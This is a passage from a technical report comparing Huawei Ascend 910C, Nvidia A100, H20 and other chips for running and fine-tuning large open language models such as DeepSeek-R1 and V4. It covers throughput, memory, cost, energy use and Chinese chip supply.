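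*Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (chinaresearchcollective, 2026), a secondary account, reports that the run lasted more than 1,500 steps without an interruption. Li and colleagues' measurements imply that each step took about 78 seconds before they improved the software and about 27 seconds afterwards. If steps in the full run were similar in length, it took between 11 and 33 hours. At the estimated CloudMatrix384 rate of 78 cents per chip-hour, even 33 hours on 1,000 complete chips would cost about $26,000.

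#### From 12 to 34 per cent of peak speed

With published open-source settings, V4-Pro's training used 11.67 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic throughput. The team raised this to 34.22 per cent, which made training almost three times as fast.

At first, communication took up 52 per cent of the processors' working time. Only a seventh of that came from exchanging tokens between experts, which Huawei's network handles well. Most came from adding up partial results and passing data between groups of layers. The team had split the attention matrices over four dies because each die has little memory. It then split them over two instead and moved other parts of the training data elsewhere.

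The optimizer state took up the most space. By the usual count, its master copy of the weights and its running averages take 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 TB for V4-Pro. The software keeps them in the servers' ordinary memory and brings them to the chips in pieces. While a chip updates one piece, the software loads the next and sends the previous one back. Even so, each die filled 52 to 55 of its 64 GB. This ruled out a schedule like the one DeepSeek uses to hide communication, because that schedule would have kept two parts of the model on every die.

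The slowest kernel was the backward pass of V4's sparse attention, in which each token looks up only selected parts of the earlier text. It took 17 per cent of computing time, more than the ordinary matrix multiplications, although the chip's arithmetic circuits were idle for most of that time. Neighbouring tokens nearly always looked up the same parts, but the software fetched them again for each token. An AI agent that the team built to write Ascend kernels made the kernel about 1.2 times as fast by having a group of tokens share one fetch. The team also replaced long chains of tiny kernels with single ones, which made one step of the expert layers nearly nine times as fast.

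An efficiency of 34 per cent is respectable and amounts to about 250 trillion operations per second for a complete 910C. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.8 million GPU-hours, which works out at about 330 trillion operations per second for each H800. The models and number formats differ, but the 910C seems to deliver roughly three quarters of an H800's training speed once experts have tuned the software. A team that relied on the open-source settings would get about a quarter of the H800's speed.

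#### What the models learned

Li and colleagues trained in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, used documents about operations research mixed with general text, mathematics and code. The second, supervised fine-tuning, used about 10,000 worked examples written largely by V4-Flash itself. The team ran the programs in these examples to check them and kept 8,881 after cleaning. A set of 50,000 uncleaned examples gave no better results overall than 10,000.

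The table averages the scores on four tests, in per cent. With four attempts, a model gets credit if any of them is correct.

| Model and setting | Original | After fine-tuning only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, one attempt | 60.5 | 66.4 | 71.8 |
| V4-Flash, one attempt, five examples in the prompt | 76.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| V4-Flash, four attempts | 70.1 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| V4-Pro, four attempts | 70.2 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

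Training raised V4-Flash's score above that of GPT-5.4-Mini, a small closed model that scored 67.8 with one attempt. But the original V4-Flash, with five examples in its prompt, scored higher than the trained version without examples. When both versions had examples, training added only about three points.

V4-Pro performed slightly worse than V4-Flash in the same setting, despite having more than five times as many parameters. The V4-Pro run is good evidence that the 910C can train a model of this size, but a company with this task would do better to train V4-Flash.

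That is also far cheaper. The longest fine-tuning run that Li and colleagues describe for V4-Flash used 64 chips (128 dies) in eight servers and finished all 800 steps without a numerical failure. It covered at most 839 million tokens, which takes about 65 quintillion operations with 13 billion active parameters. If V4-Flash trained as efficiently as V4-Pro, the run took between one hour with the tuned software and a little over three with the original settings. Using the chips for that long would cost less than 200 dollars.

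### Pretraining on Ascend, and DeepSeek's failure

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips went much worse. According to Tom's Hardware, reports in August 2025 said the company could not complete a single successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

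Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Ascend processors, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the company still trained the model on Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged a role for its processors but that their share of the training is unknown. All three could be right if most of the training ran on Nvidia chips.

In June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. That changed in July, when *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the delivery company Meituan had built LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, without any Nvidia hardware.

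China Telecom has trained on Ascend for longer. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how the company's engineers scaled a family of models to the trillion-parameter range on Ascend clusters. In November 2026 the company released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It pretrained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the developers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C. Somebody who fine-tunes an existing model can't redesign its architecture and has to get it to work on the chip as it is.

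*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports the best speed measurement for pretraining, from a test of a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 complete 910Cs. The chips processed 421,000 tokens per second, using 19.1 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. At that rate, a training set as large as DeepSeek-V3's would take 406 days on these 384 chips, or about 20 days on 20 times as many if the work divided perfectly. A typical fine-tuning job of ten million tokens would take 24 seconds. The measurement covers only 21 steps, so it does not show how well the system would hold up over a long run. Unlike in the V4-Pro run, exchanging tokens between experts caused the most communication overhead, so the best way to divide a model among these chips varies from case to case.

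### Does the 910C pass the fine-tuning test?

A server with eight 910Cs should handle LoRA fine-tuning of R1 easily. It can hold the model at 8 bits, with room for the matrices LoRA adds. At a tenth of peak speed, a pass through 10 million tokens would take about 40 minutes. Huawei also supplies reference code for fine-tuning V4, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

It also passes for full-parameter training, at least for an organisation that has skilled engineers and enough chips. Memory sets the minimum:

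| Model | Memory for full-parameter training | 910Cs needed to hold it | 910Cs needed with optimizer state in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.7 TB | 84 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.6 TB | 200 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.8 TB | 350 | 88 |

These minimums leave no room for intermediate results, so a real job needs considerably more chips. Serving takes far fewer chips. The instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* specify two servers with eight 128 GB chips each to run a 4-bit version of the model.

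It is less certain that Chinese chips can handle reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of what reasoning models can do and which Li and colleagues list as future work. The hardware looks adequate. In published tests, Huawei's 910C generates tokens about as fast as an H800, and it seems to train about three quarters as fast. At those speeds, the runs for R1-Zero and R1 would take 12 to 16 days on 512 910Cs, but the software would have to switch between generating and training throughout without a serious fault.

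The software company iFlytek says it has done something similar. *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, claimed a breakthrough in training for long tasks on Chinese chips when the company released Spark-X2.6, an open model with 293 billion parameters. He made the claim at the company's own event, without the measurements that Li and colleagues provide.

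### Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and Hygon

Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors have mainly shown that they can run new models soon after release. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Cambricon supported it the same day through vLLM and published its code, according to TrendForce. Previously, only Nvidia's chips had been ready this early, and other makers usually took months.

In November more than ten Chinese chipmakers did the same for SenseTime's model SenseNova Loop-9B. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), also in the Global Times, names Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin. Loop-9B was a much easier test because it fits on a single card. Its name suggests nine billion parameters, which take up about 18 GB at 16 bits. The chipmakers therefore did not have to show that their chips can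 run a model split across several cards.

Release-day support helps companies that want to serve a model, but it doesn't indicate how fast the model will run, and it doesn't require backward kernels, which training needs. No one has yet shown that these makers' chips can train a frontier-class open model.

### How many chips China can make

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compares the plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and argues that China's gap with the United States is wide and growing. The best American chips then had about five times the processing performance of Huawei's best, and by late 2027 they should have 17 times as much. The main reason is that export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

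Huawei doesn't make enough chips to make up for this. Estimates of its output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. For 2026, McGuire assumes that it will make one million, or two million at most. Even two million would give it only about 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia produces that year. Actual output may be lower. If the 2025 estimates are right, the doubling of Chinese production that the Financial Times reported for 2026 would mean 400,000 to 800,000 chips.

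High-bandwidth memory limits production as well. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips with two dies each, but could complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei has developed its own for the Ascend 950. According to chinaresearchcollective, the version for decode and training has 144 GB, slightly more than the 910C. The shortage is a particular problem for full-parameter training, which makes it important to move the optimizer state to ordinary memory.

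Chinese buyers are nevertheless switching to domestic chips. Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail. They spent 30 per cent of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products in July 2026 and planned to raise this to 46 per cent within a year. The government also wants domestic companies to supply at least 80 per cent of the core technology in a data-centre programme worth 2 trillion yuan (294 billion dollars).

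The survey is the closest thing to a market-share figure for 2026, but it covers budgets and intentions at a small number of companies, not chips sold. It is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that its share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips is effectively zero, unless the executives were counting gaming cards, rented chips or old stock. Buyers who switch to Chinese chips do not necessarily consider them as good as American ones. Many have little choice, and the very large orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 suggest that they would still buy more American hardware if they could.

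McGuire's comparison matters most for companies that want to pretrain the next leading model or serve hundreds of millions of people, and much less for those adapting an existing model. Fine-tuning on even 1,000 complete 910Cs would use less than 0.3 per cent of the 384,000 in the machines that Huawei said it had deployed by September. The scarcity affects fine-tuning mainly through competition for the same chips, because a cluster cannot serve a model while it is training one. Developers are already short of computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax released its M4 model in December, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint.

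## A100-generation cards: new models on 2020 hardware

A shortage of new chips gives companies a reason to keep old ones running. Nvidia has needed a US licence since 2022 to sell China the A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, but many were already there. Chinese companies also own the A800, which Nvidia sold them until October 2023. The A800 is an A100 with its links to other cards slowed from 600 to 400 GB per second.

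### What the A100 has and lacks

The A100 has either 40 or 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory. According to Nvidia, the fastest 80 GB version reads 2,039 GB per second and uses up to 400 watts.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 4,000 | 3,350 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 312 | 148 | 989 |
| INT8 arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 624 | 296 | 1,979 |
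| FP8 arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | None | 296 | 1,979 |
| Links between chips (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 900 |

The A100 does arithmetic twice as fast as the H20 but reads its memory half as fast. Its main handicap is the lack of circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. DeepSeek published R1 in the 8-bit format FP8, and the experts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are in the 4-bit format MXFP4. The A100 has circuits for 4-bit integers, but they cannot process MXFP4 weights directly because MXFP4's values, unlike integers, are not evenly spaced.

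The newer H100 also lacks 4-bit floating-point circuits, so the cloud company Lambda tells its H100 customers to run an FP8 version of V4-Flash. The A100 has no circuits for either format and relies more on software.

### Fitting DeepSeek-R1 onto A100s

The simplest solution is to expand R1's weights from FP8 to BF16, which the A100 handles natively, but this doubles the memory they take. Converting them to INT8 avoids the extra memory use and lets the chip use its faster 8-bit circuits.

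An operator can also leave the weights at 8 or 4 bits and expand them just before use, though the arithmetic then runs at the slower 16-bit speed. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* lists the A100 among the cards that can run FP8 models only this way, using a set of kernels called Marlin. DeepSeek's weights need an extra step because each block of weights has its own scale factor, and a contributor to SGLang adapted the Marlin kernels to handle it.

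The table shows how many 80 GB cards R1 needs with each method. The last column comes from SGLang's deployment guide, *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Method | Weights | Cards for the weights alone | Cards SGLang recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand to BF16 | 1,342 GB | 17 | 32 |
| Keep FP8, expand during computation | 671 GB | 9 | Not listed |
| Convert to INT8 | 671 GB | 9 | 16 |
| 4-bit weights, expand during computation | 356 GB | 5 | 8 |

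Three servers with eight cards each would have enough memory for the BF16 version. SGLang probably recommends four because R1 has 128 attention heads, which divide evenly among 32 cards but not among 24.

At 4 bits, one server has about 284 GB left for the KV cache. That is enough for around 60 conversations of 8,192 tokens if every card keeps a full copy of the cache, as in ordinary tensor parallelism, or nearly 500 if each card handles its own conversations. A server with eight 40 GB cards has 320 GB in total and can't hold the weights.

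The 4-bit version loses little accuracy. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues compared several versions of DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same structure as R1, with DeepSeek's own FP8 service:

| Test, % correct | FP8 | 4-bit | Mixed 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 57.9 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 31.3 |
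| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.5 | 59.1 | 60.2 | 46.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.7 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 37.0 |

The 4-bit version's largest loss is on AIME, where scores varied by three to four points between runs. The mixed 3-bit version, which uses more bits for some parts of the model than for others, scored higher on AIME than the 4-bit version, so chance probably explains some of the difference. The model is much worse at 2 bits.

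### Meituan's INT8 version of R1

Meituan, the delivery company that later trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia hardware, published INT8 versions of R1 in early 2025. As Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* describes, its engineers expanded the weights to BF16 and then rounded them to whole numbers between −127 and 127. Each group of weights has a scale factor:

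scale = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 127

If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, the scale is 0.0039. A weight of 0.1 becomes 25 and reads back as 0.098. But if the group also contains a weight of 5, the scale is ten times as large, and 0.1 becomes 3 and reads back as 0.118. With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights, but multiplication needs more rescaling. Meituan tried two groupings, blocks of 128 by 128 weights and whole columns.

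The engineers tested the versions on 32 A100s. The BF16 model needed all 32 cards, while each INT8 version ran as two copies, with 16 cards per copy.

| Version | Output tokens/s, 32 cards | GSM8K (school mathematics), % | MMLU (general knowledge), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3,342 | 95.5 | 87.1 |
| INT8, blocks | 4,450 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| INT8, columns | 5,036 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

Meituan reports no loss of accuracy, but its two fairly easy tests are not enough to establish this. Huawei compared an INT8 version of R1 with DeepSeek's service on 16 benchmarks, and the results support the same conclusion.

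Meituan gives the load as "qps=128", which normally means 128 queries per second. That would leave only 39 tokens for each answer, so the figure more likely means 128 simultaneous requests. In that case, each user of the faster INT8 version received about 39 tokens per second, almost twice a comfortable reading speed.

The best result is 157 output tokens per second per card, less than half of the roughly 340 that Ant Group's H20s reached, counting prefill chips. Meituan split the model with tensor parallelism and did not run prefill and decode on separate servers as Ant did, so better software could close part of the gap.

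### Running the models of 2026

R1 is now easy to run on the A100 because its attention works with older kernels. DeepSeek's newer models use sparse attention, and the fast kernels for it are written for newer chips. vLLM's support for DeepSeek-V3.2 relies on two of DeepSeek's kernel libraries, FlashMLA and DeepGEMM. When V4 came out in April 2026, LMSYS's list of supported hardware included the H100's generation, the newer Blackwell generation, AMD chips and neural processors, but not the A100.

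Volunteers and researchers have since made V4-Flash run on the card. Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, used an AI agent called MetaInfer to adapt it to A800s. An existing public version converted whole FP8 matrices to a larger format before multiplying them. With long texts, the temporary copies filled the memory and stopped the program. The agent wrote a kernel that converts one small tile at a time. It also made generation faster in 42 of 45 tests, by 6.7 per cent on average, but the average wait for the first token grew by almost 5 per cent.

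With two users and prompts of about 1,000 tokens, each user received 48 tokens per second. With eight users, each received 30 tokens per second and waited 3.5 seconds for the answer to begin. Even if all of V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters were 16-bit, the memory bandwidth of eight cards would allow more than 600 tokens per second for one user. Reading the weights therefore takes a small part of the time, so there should be room for improvement.

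The developer yobo2u reached much higher speeds by predicting extra tokens. yobo2u's version keeps the experts at 4 bits, stores everything else in BF16 and takes up 173 GB. On eight A800s, it generated 217 tokens per second for one user, who waited 0.3 seconds for the first token. With 16 users, it generated 1,232 tokens per second in total, or 77 per user. These are averages over prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and all 900 test requests succeeded.

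The model accepted an average of about four tokens per step, so the cards completed about 54 steps per second. That is close to the 48 tokens per second that Chen and colleagues measured, and they don't mention predicting extra tokens. The number of tokens accepted per step rose with context length, from three at 1,000 tokens to five at 128,000.

These successes took considerable work, and each new model needs more. yobo2u's weights load only in one version of SGLang with a special patch. When Chen and colleagues moved on to GLM 5.3 Flash, the agent could reuse its general methods, such as storing FP8 numbers as plain bytes and decoding them in software. But it had to write new code for the model's attention and experts, and the researchers confirmed only that the result handles short requests on eight A800s.

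Smaller dense models are easier to run, though they also need patches. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A8* recommends 4-bit weights with INT8 arithmetic for the A100 and the RTX 3090, a gaming card of the same generation. vLLM restricts the necessary kernels to the H100's generation, but a small change enables them on the older cards. Two RTX 3090s then generate 47 tokens per second for one user and 416 across 32 users, who typically wait over 14 seconds for the first token.

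Most software optimization work targets new chips. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes how software changes between April and June 2026 raised V4-Pro's total throughput on Nvidia's GB300 about fivefold at the same speed per user. A100 owners get few of these improvements unless somebody rewrites them for the older chip.

### Fine-tuning on A100s

The missing formats matter less for fine-tuning because it usually uses BF16 arithmetic. The A100 was the standard training chip before the H100. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,048 A100s in about 21 days, at nearly half their peak speed.

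Fine-tuning small models takes few cards. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples, which took three hours on eight 80 GB A100s. The same year, "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" described training LoRA matrices on top of a frozen 4-bit model. This method fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single 48 GB card, so an 80 GB A100 has ample memory for it.

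Reinforcement learning also works at this scale. The DeepScaleR project at Berkeley used 8 and later 32 A100s to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, which took 3,800 card-hours. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8 to 43.1 per cent.

R1 is a hundred times as large as Alpaca's model, but fine-tuning it using LoRA with 4-bit weights needs under 500 GB of memory and should fit on one server. One pass through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about 100 minutes at a tenth of peak speed, or 40 minutes at a quarter. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the software would have to train through R1's quantized experts without expanding them all at once.

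Full-parameter training of R1 needs at least 135 A100s with 80 GB of memory each. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning on 512 A100s would take between 19 and 73 days, compared with about 12 days on DeepSeek's H800s. The estimate is 19 days if memory bandwidth limits speed, and 73 days if arithmetic does and the A100s use BF16 while the H800s use FP8. Training newer models would also require backward kernels for their attention.

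### Has the A100 retired?

Rental prices suggest not. In November 2026 the median listed price of an A100 was 1.94 dollars an hour, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Dividing each chip's price by its speed shows what renters are paying for:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent per 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth | Rent per quadrillion 8-bit operations/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | $0.95 | $3.11 |
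| H100 | $3.92 | $1.17 | $1.98 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $0.96 | $2.33 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $1.00 | $1.78 |

Bandwidth costs about the same on a six-year-old A100 as on the newer B200, but arithmetic costs far more on the A100. With equally good software, an A100 would be about a fifth cheaper than an H100 for work limited by bandwidth and over 50 per cent more expensive for work limited by arithmetic. The index mixes 40 GB and 80 GB cards, so the 80 GB version, which suits large models better, probably costs somewhat more than the median.

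Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that A100 rental prices had risen nearly 15 per cent since the start of the year. Half a year earlier, after the investor Michael Burry had criticised how long cloud companies expect their chips to last, she said that the first A100s were still "running at full utilization", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. Nvidia clearly benefits from saying so, since customers pay more for chips that last, but a shortage of newer chips makes the claim believable. For *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s to rent and found that half of the providers it asked were completely sold out.

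Rental prices also give a rough idea of what a used card is worth. A card rented out half the time at the median price brings in about 8,500 dollars a year before costs, so its owner has little reason to sell it cheaply.

#### Cost and power per token

At these rents, Meituan's 32 cards cost 62 dollars an hour and produce a million R1 tokens for 3.42 dollars. H100s at the speeds SGLang's developers measured would cost roughly a dollar per million tokens, for requests like those in Ant's tests. Running V4-Flash on yobo2u's eight cards costs 21 dollars per million tokens with one user and 3.50 dollars with 16, and more users would lower the cost further.

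A company that bought its A100s years ago may count only the cost of electricity. If a server draws twice as much power as its cards alone, Meituan's four servers use about 26 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 11 cents per million tokens. The company still gives up the rent it could have charged, but if it has no customers for the cards or cannot legally rent them out, running its own models on them is very cheap.

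The same million tokens take 1.4 kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.17 on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and 0.04 on Nvidia's GB200 rack. The real gap is smaller, because the Huawei and Nvidia figures cover only decode and Meituan's software was far from optimal. An operator with limited power still has a strong reason to replace A100s, since newer chips could produce many times more tokens with the same electricity.

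#### Failures and remaining stock

In 2024, Meta engineers published failure rates for two clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100s. Jobs on eight cards ran for an average of 48 days before a failure, while jobs on 1,024 cards ran for eight hours. An eight-card server that holds its own copy of a model would fail about eight times a year, which is easy to manage if other servers can take over its users. The cards were at most about four years old at the time, so six-year-old cards may fail more often.

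Nvidia doesn't publish how many A100s and A800s it has sold. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had already built a cluster of 10,000 A100s. If Nvidia delivered the full order, those 100,000 A800s together have a fifth of the arithmetic speed of the million H20s that China had in early 2025, but 5 per cent of their memory bandwidth. At Meituan's rate, they could handle about 400,000 conversations with R1 at once.

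### The four tests

Memory is not a serious obstacle for an owner with several servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights fill 11 of the 80 GB cards, which takes two servers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fill 20, which takes three. But the models will run only if somebody adapts their kernels for these cards.

Once that work is done, the A100 is fast enough for one user. At 217 tokens per second, V4-Flash generates a 10,000-token draft in 46 seconds. Rented A100s are a poor choice for serving many users if H100s are available, since on the evidence so far each token costs about three times as much. A company can serve its staff at a bearable cost on A100s it already owns, or on rented ones if the work is valuable enough.

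Old cards compare best in fine-tuning. At the median rent, the 100-minute LoRA job on R1 would cost about 26 dollars. An organisation with several hundred cards can do full-parameter training, but at that size the 16-bit arithmetic and frequent failures make newer chips much more attractive.

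## The cases compared: one user, one company, hundreds of millions of users

DeepSeek-R1 fits on eight H20s, eight Ascend 910Cs, eight RTX PRO 5500s, eight A100s or one computer with two gaming cards. These setups differ much more in how many people they can serve, and at what cost. The table compares the six cases on the four tests. Two cases share the 910C column because it is the main Chinese chip for both serving and post-training.

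| | H20 | Gaming cards with system memory | RTX PRO 5500 | Ascend 910C | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up that holds R1 | 8 chips, 8-bit | 2 RTX 5090s and 1.15 TB, 8-bit | 8 cards, 4-bit | 8 chips, 8-bit | 8 cards, 4-bit |
| Tokens/s for one user | 38 (V3.1) | 21.5 | Up to 120 | 67 (on a shared machine) | 217 (V4-Flash) |
| Output tokens/s per chip, many users | 340 | 17 | 230 | 1,000 | 157 |
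| Cost per million output tokens | $0.60 | $7–16 | $0.80–2 | $0.21 | $3.42 |
| Energy per million output tokens | 0.65 kWh | 12–19 kWh | Unknown | 0.4 kWh | 1.4 kWh |
| LoRA, 10 million tokens | 6 hours (Hunyuan-Large) | 3 days (V3) | 40 minutes to 2 hours | 40 minutes | 40 to 100 minutes |
| Chips to hold R1 for full-parameter training | 112 | Not feasible | 128 | 84 | 135 |

The figures for many users include the chips that process prompts. Costs assume constant full load and spread the purchase price over four years, except for the A100, where they are rental prices. The energy figures are estimates that assume H20 and A100 servers draw twice the chips' rated 400 watts and the gaming machine draws 1.5 kilowatts. All figures in the RTX PRO 5500 column are calculations, as are the LoRA times for the 910C and A100.

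### Which figures are comparable

The H20 and 910C tests are the most comparable. Both used R1 with 4,096-token prompts and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. Each 910C doing decode generated almost three times as many tokens as an H20, but the tests don't match exactly, because answers were 1,536 tokens long in Ant Group's H20 test and 256 in Huawei's 910C test.

The figures for one user are much harder to compare. The A100 reached 217 tokens per second, but it was running V4-Flash, which uses about a third as many parameters per token as R1, and its software predicted several tokens at once. The H20's 38 tokens per second comes from a benchmark with ordinary software. A later version of the H20 reached 271 with specialised software on the far larger V4-Pro, so the table doesn't show that the A100 is faster.

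Prompt length can change a result as much as the choice of chip. In LMSYS's tests of V4-Pro on 32 H20s, each chip generated 703 tokens per second with 4,000-token prompts, but at most 177 with million-token prompts. Huawei's tests of the 910C showed that the speed promised to each user matters about as much.

Software also improves quickly. The system that reached 703 tokens per second managed 320 before its engineers optimised it. LMSYS measured 7,583 output tokens per second on each GB200 in June 2025, and a later test with the same model and prompt length reached 13,386. If two chips differ by less than about a factor of two, the difference may therefore only reflect when each was tested and how good the engineers were.

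Costs are just as uncertain. The Institute for Progress estimates that running models on Nvidia's H100 generation costs between one and five times as much as on the newer Blackwell chips, depending on the workload. The only differences in the table large enough to trust are the gaming machine's high cost and the A100's low output compared with the 910C.

### What the cases have in common

A model needs enough memory to run at all, and how fast it answers one person depends mostly on bandwidth, so two gaming cards and a terabyte of ordinary memory can run a model that no single data-centre chip can. Arithmetic speed matters more when a service has many users at once. The 910C has a fifth less bandwidth than the H20 but about five times its 8-bit arithmetic speed, and it serves far more people. US rules based on arithmetic speed therefore restrict large services more than private use.

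The mixture-of-experts design also helps weak hardware, but mainly when there are only one or two users.

For fine-tuning, the method matters more than the chip. LoRA fine-tuning of R1 fits on one server of almost any kind in the table, while full-parameter training needs at least 84 chips. Only the 910C has a published record of full-parameter training on a model larger than R1, although large clusters of H20s or A100s also have enough memory.

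Late software affects nearly every case, from the A100 to the Ascend chips. A three-month delay is a serious problem when the strongest open models lead for only a few months. Large companies can write the missing code themselves, so the delay mainly hurts small ones.

Operators can also combine different chips and give each the work that suits it. In tests on small models that read images, *Cost-Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference via Cross-Tier GPU Heterogeneity* (2026) paired A100s with consumer cards. The mixed system reached 83 per cent of the throughput of an all-A100 system at 59 per cent of the cost. An owner of H20s could similarly process prompts on RTX PRO 5500s, which can do about twice as much arithmetic per second, and keep the H20s for decode. Nobody has published such a test with a model of R1's size.

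### Links, power, reliability and supply

The links between chips explain much of the 910C's lead. They let Huawei spread one copy of R1 over 160 chips, so each expert handles about 960 tokens at every step. Each expert handles about 32 tokens in Ant's groups of 16 H20s and about eight on a server of eight RTX PRO 5500s. The 910C therefore processes far more tokens each time it reads an expert's weights.

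The same design makes faults more serious. A failure in Huawei's decode group can interrupt 15,360 conversations, compared with 512 in one of Ant's. A failure in a single server with its own copy of the model affects only that server's users.

Batching requests saves more energy than switching data-centre chips. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* reports 5.16 kilowatt-hours per million tokens for one request at a time and 0.73 for 64 at once, a sevenfold difference, though these figures seem to count prompt tokens as well as output. The most efficient data-centre chip in the table is three or four times as efficient as the least. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is about a tenth of the H20's cost, so power matters mainly where the grid can't supply enough of it.

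The options differ most in supply. China had about a million H20s in early 2025 and Huawei has deployed about 384,000 910Cs, while the documented stock of A100s and A800s is only about 110,000. One buyer expects 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s by the end of 2027. Only Huawei's supply is free of US export licensing, but it is also limited. China can make the equivalent of 227,000 to 606,000 H100-generation chips a year, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank.

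### One example at three scales

Suppose a researcher, a company with 1,000 staff and a public service with 100 million daily users all run R1. Each request has a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,536-token answer, as in Ant's tests. The researcher makes 60 requests a day, each employee makes 20 and each user of the public service makes five. A fifth of the company's daily requests come in its busiest hour, and the public service's peak request rate is twice its average.

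| | One researcher | 1,000 staff | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per user per day | 246,000 | 82,000 | 20,500 |
| Output tokens per user per day | 92,000 | 31,000 | 7,700 |
| Answers in progress at peak | 1 | 85 | 890,000 |
| H20s | 8 | 24 | 49,000 |
| RTX 5090s with system memory | 2 | 100 | Over 1 million |
| RTX PRO 5500s | 8 | 16 | 80,000–160,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs | 8 | 24 | 18,000 |
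| A100s | 8 | 16 | 113,000 |

These are rough numbers, based on the speeds measured or calculated for each chip. They include no spare chips for failures.

#### One researcher

The researcher's chips would be idle most of the time, because even the gaming machine takes only 71 minutes a day to generate 92,000 tokens. The other set-ups need eight chips because of the model's size, but one person has little use for the extra speed.

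The gaming machine costs 22 to 29 dollars a day over four years. Renting eight A100s for two hours a day costs about 31 dollars a day, so someone who can fit the work into two hours pays roughly the same and gets a faster machine. The gaming machine is better for confidential data or for an agent that works through the night. It can generate at most 1.9 million tokens a day for one user.

#### A company with 1,000 staff

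At peak, the company needs about 1,700 output tokens per second. Each gaming machine produces 34, so the company would need about 50 machines, which would cost $1.3 to $1.9 million. Three H20 servers would cost about $590,000, including the network and four years of electricity. Two would generate answers and one would process prompts, which is the smallest version of Ant's layout. The 910C estimate uses the same layout.

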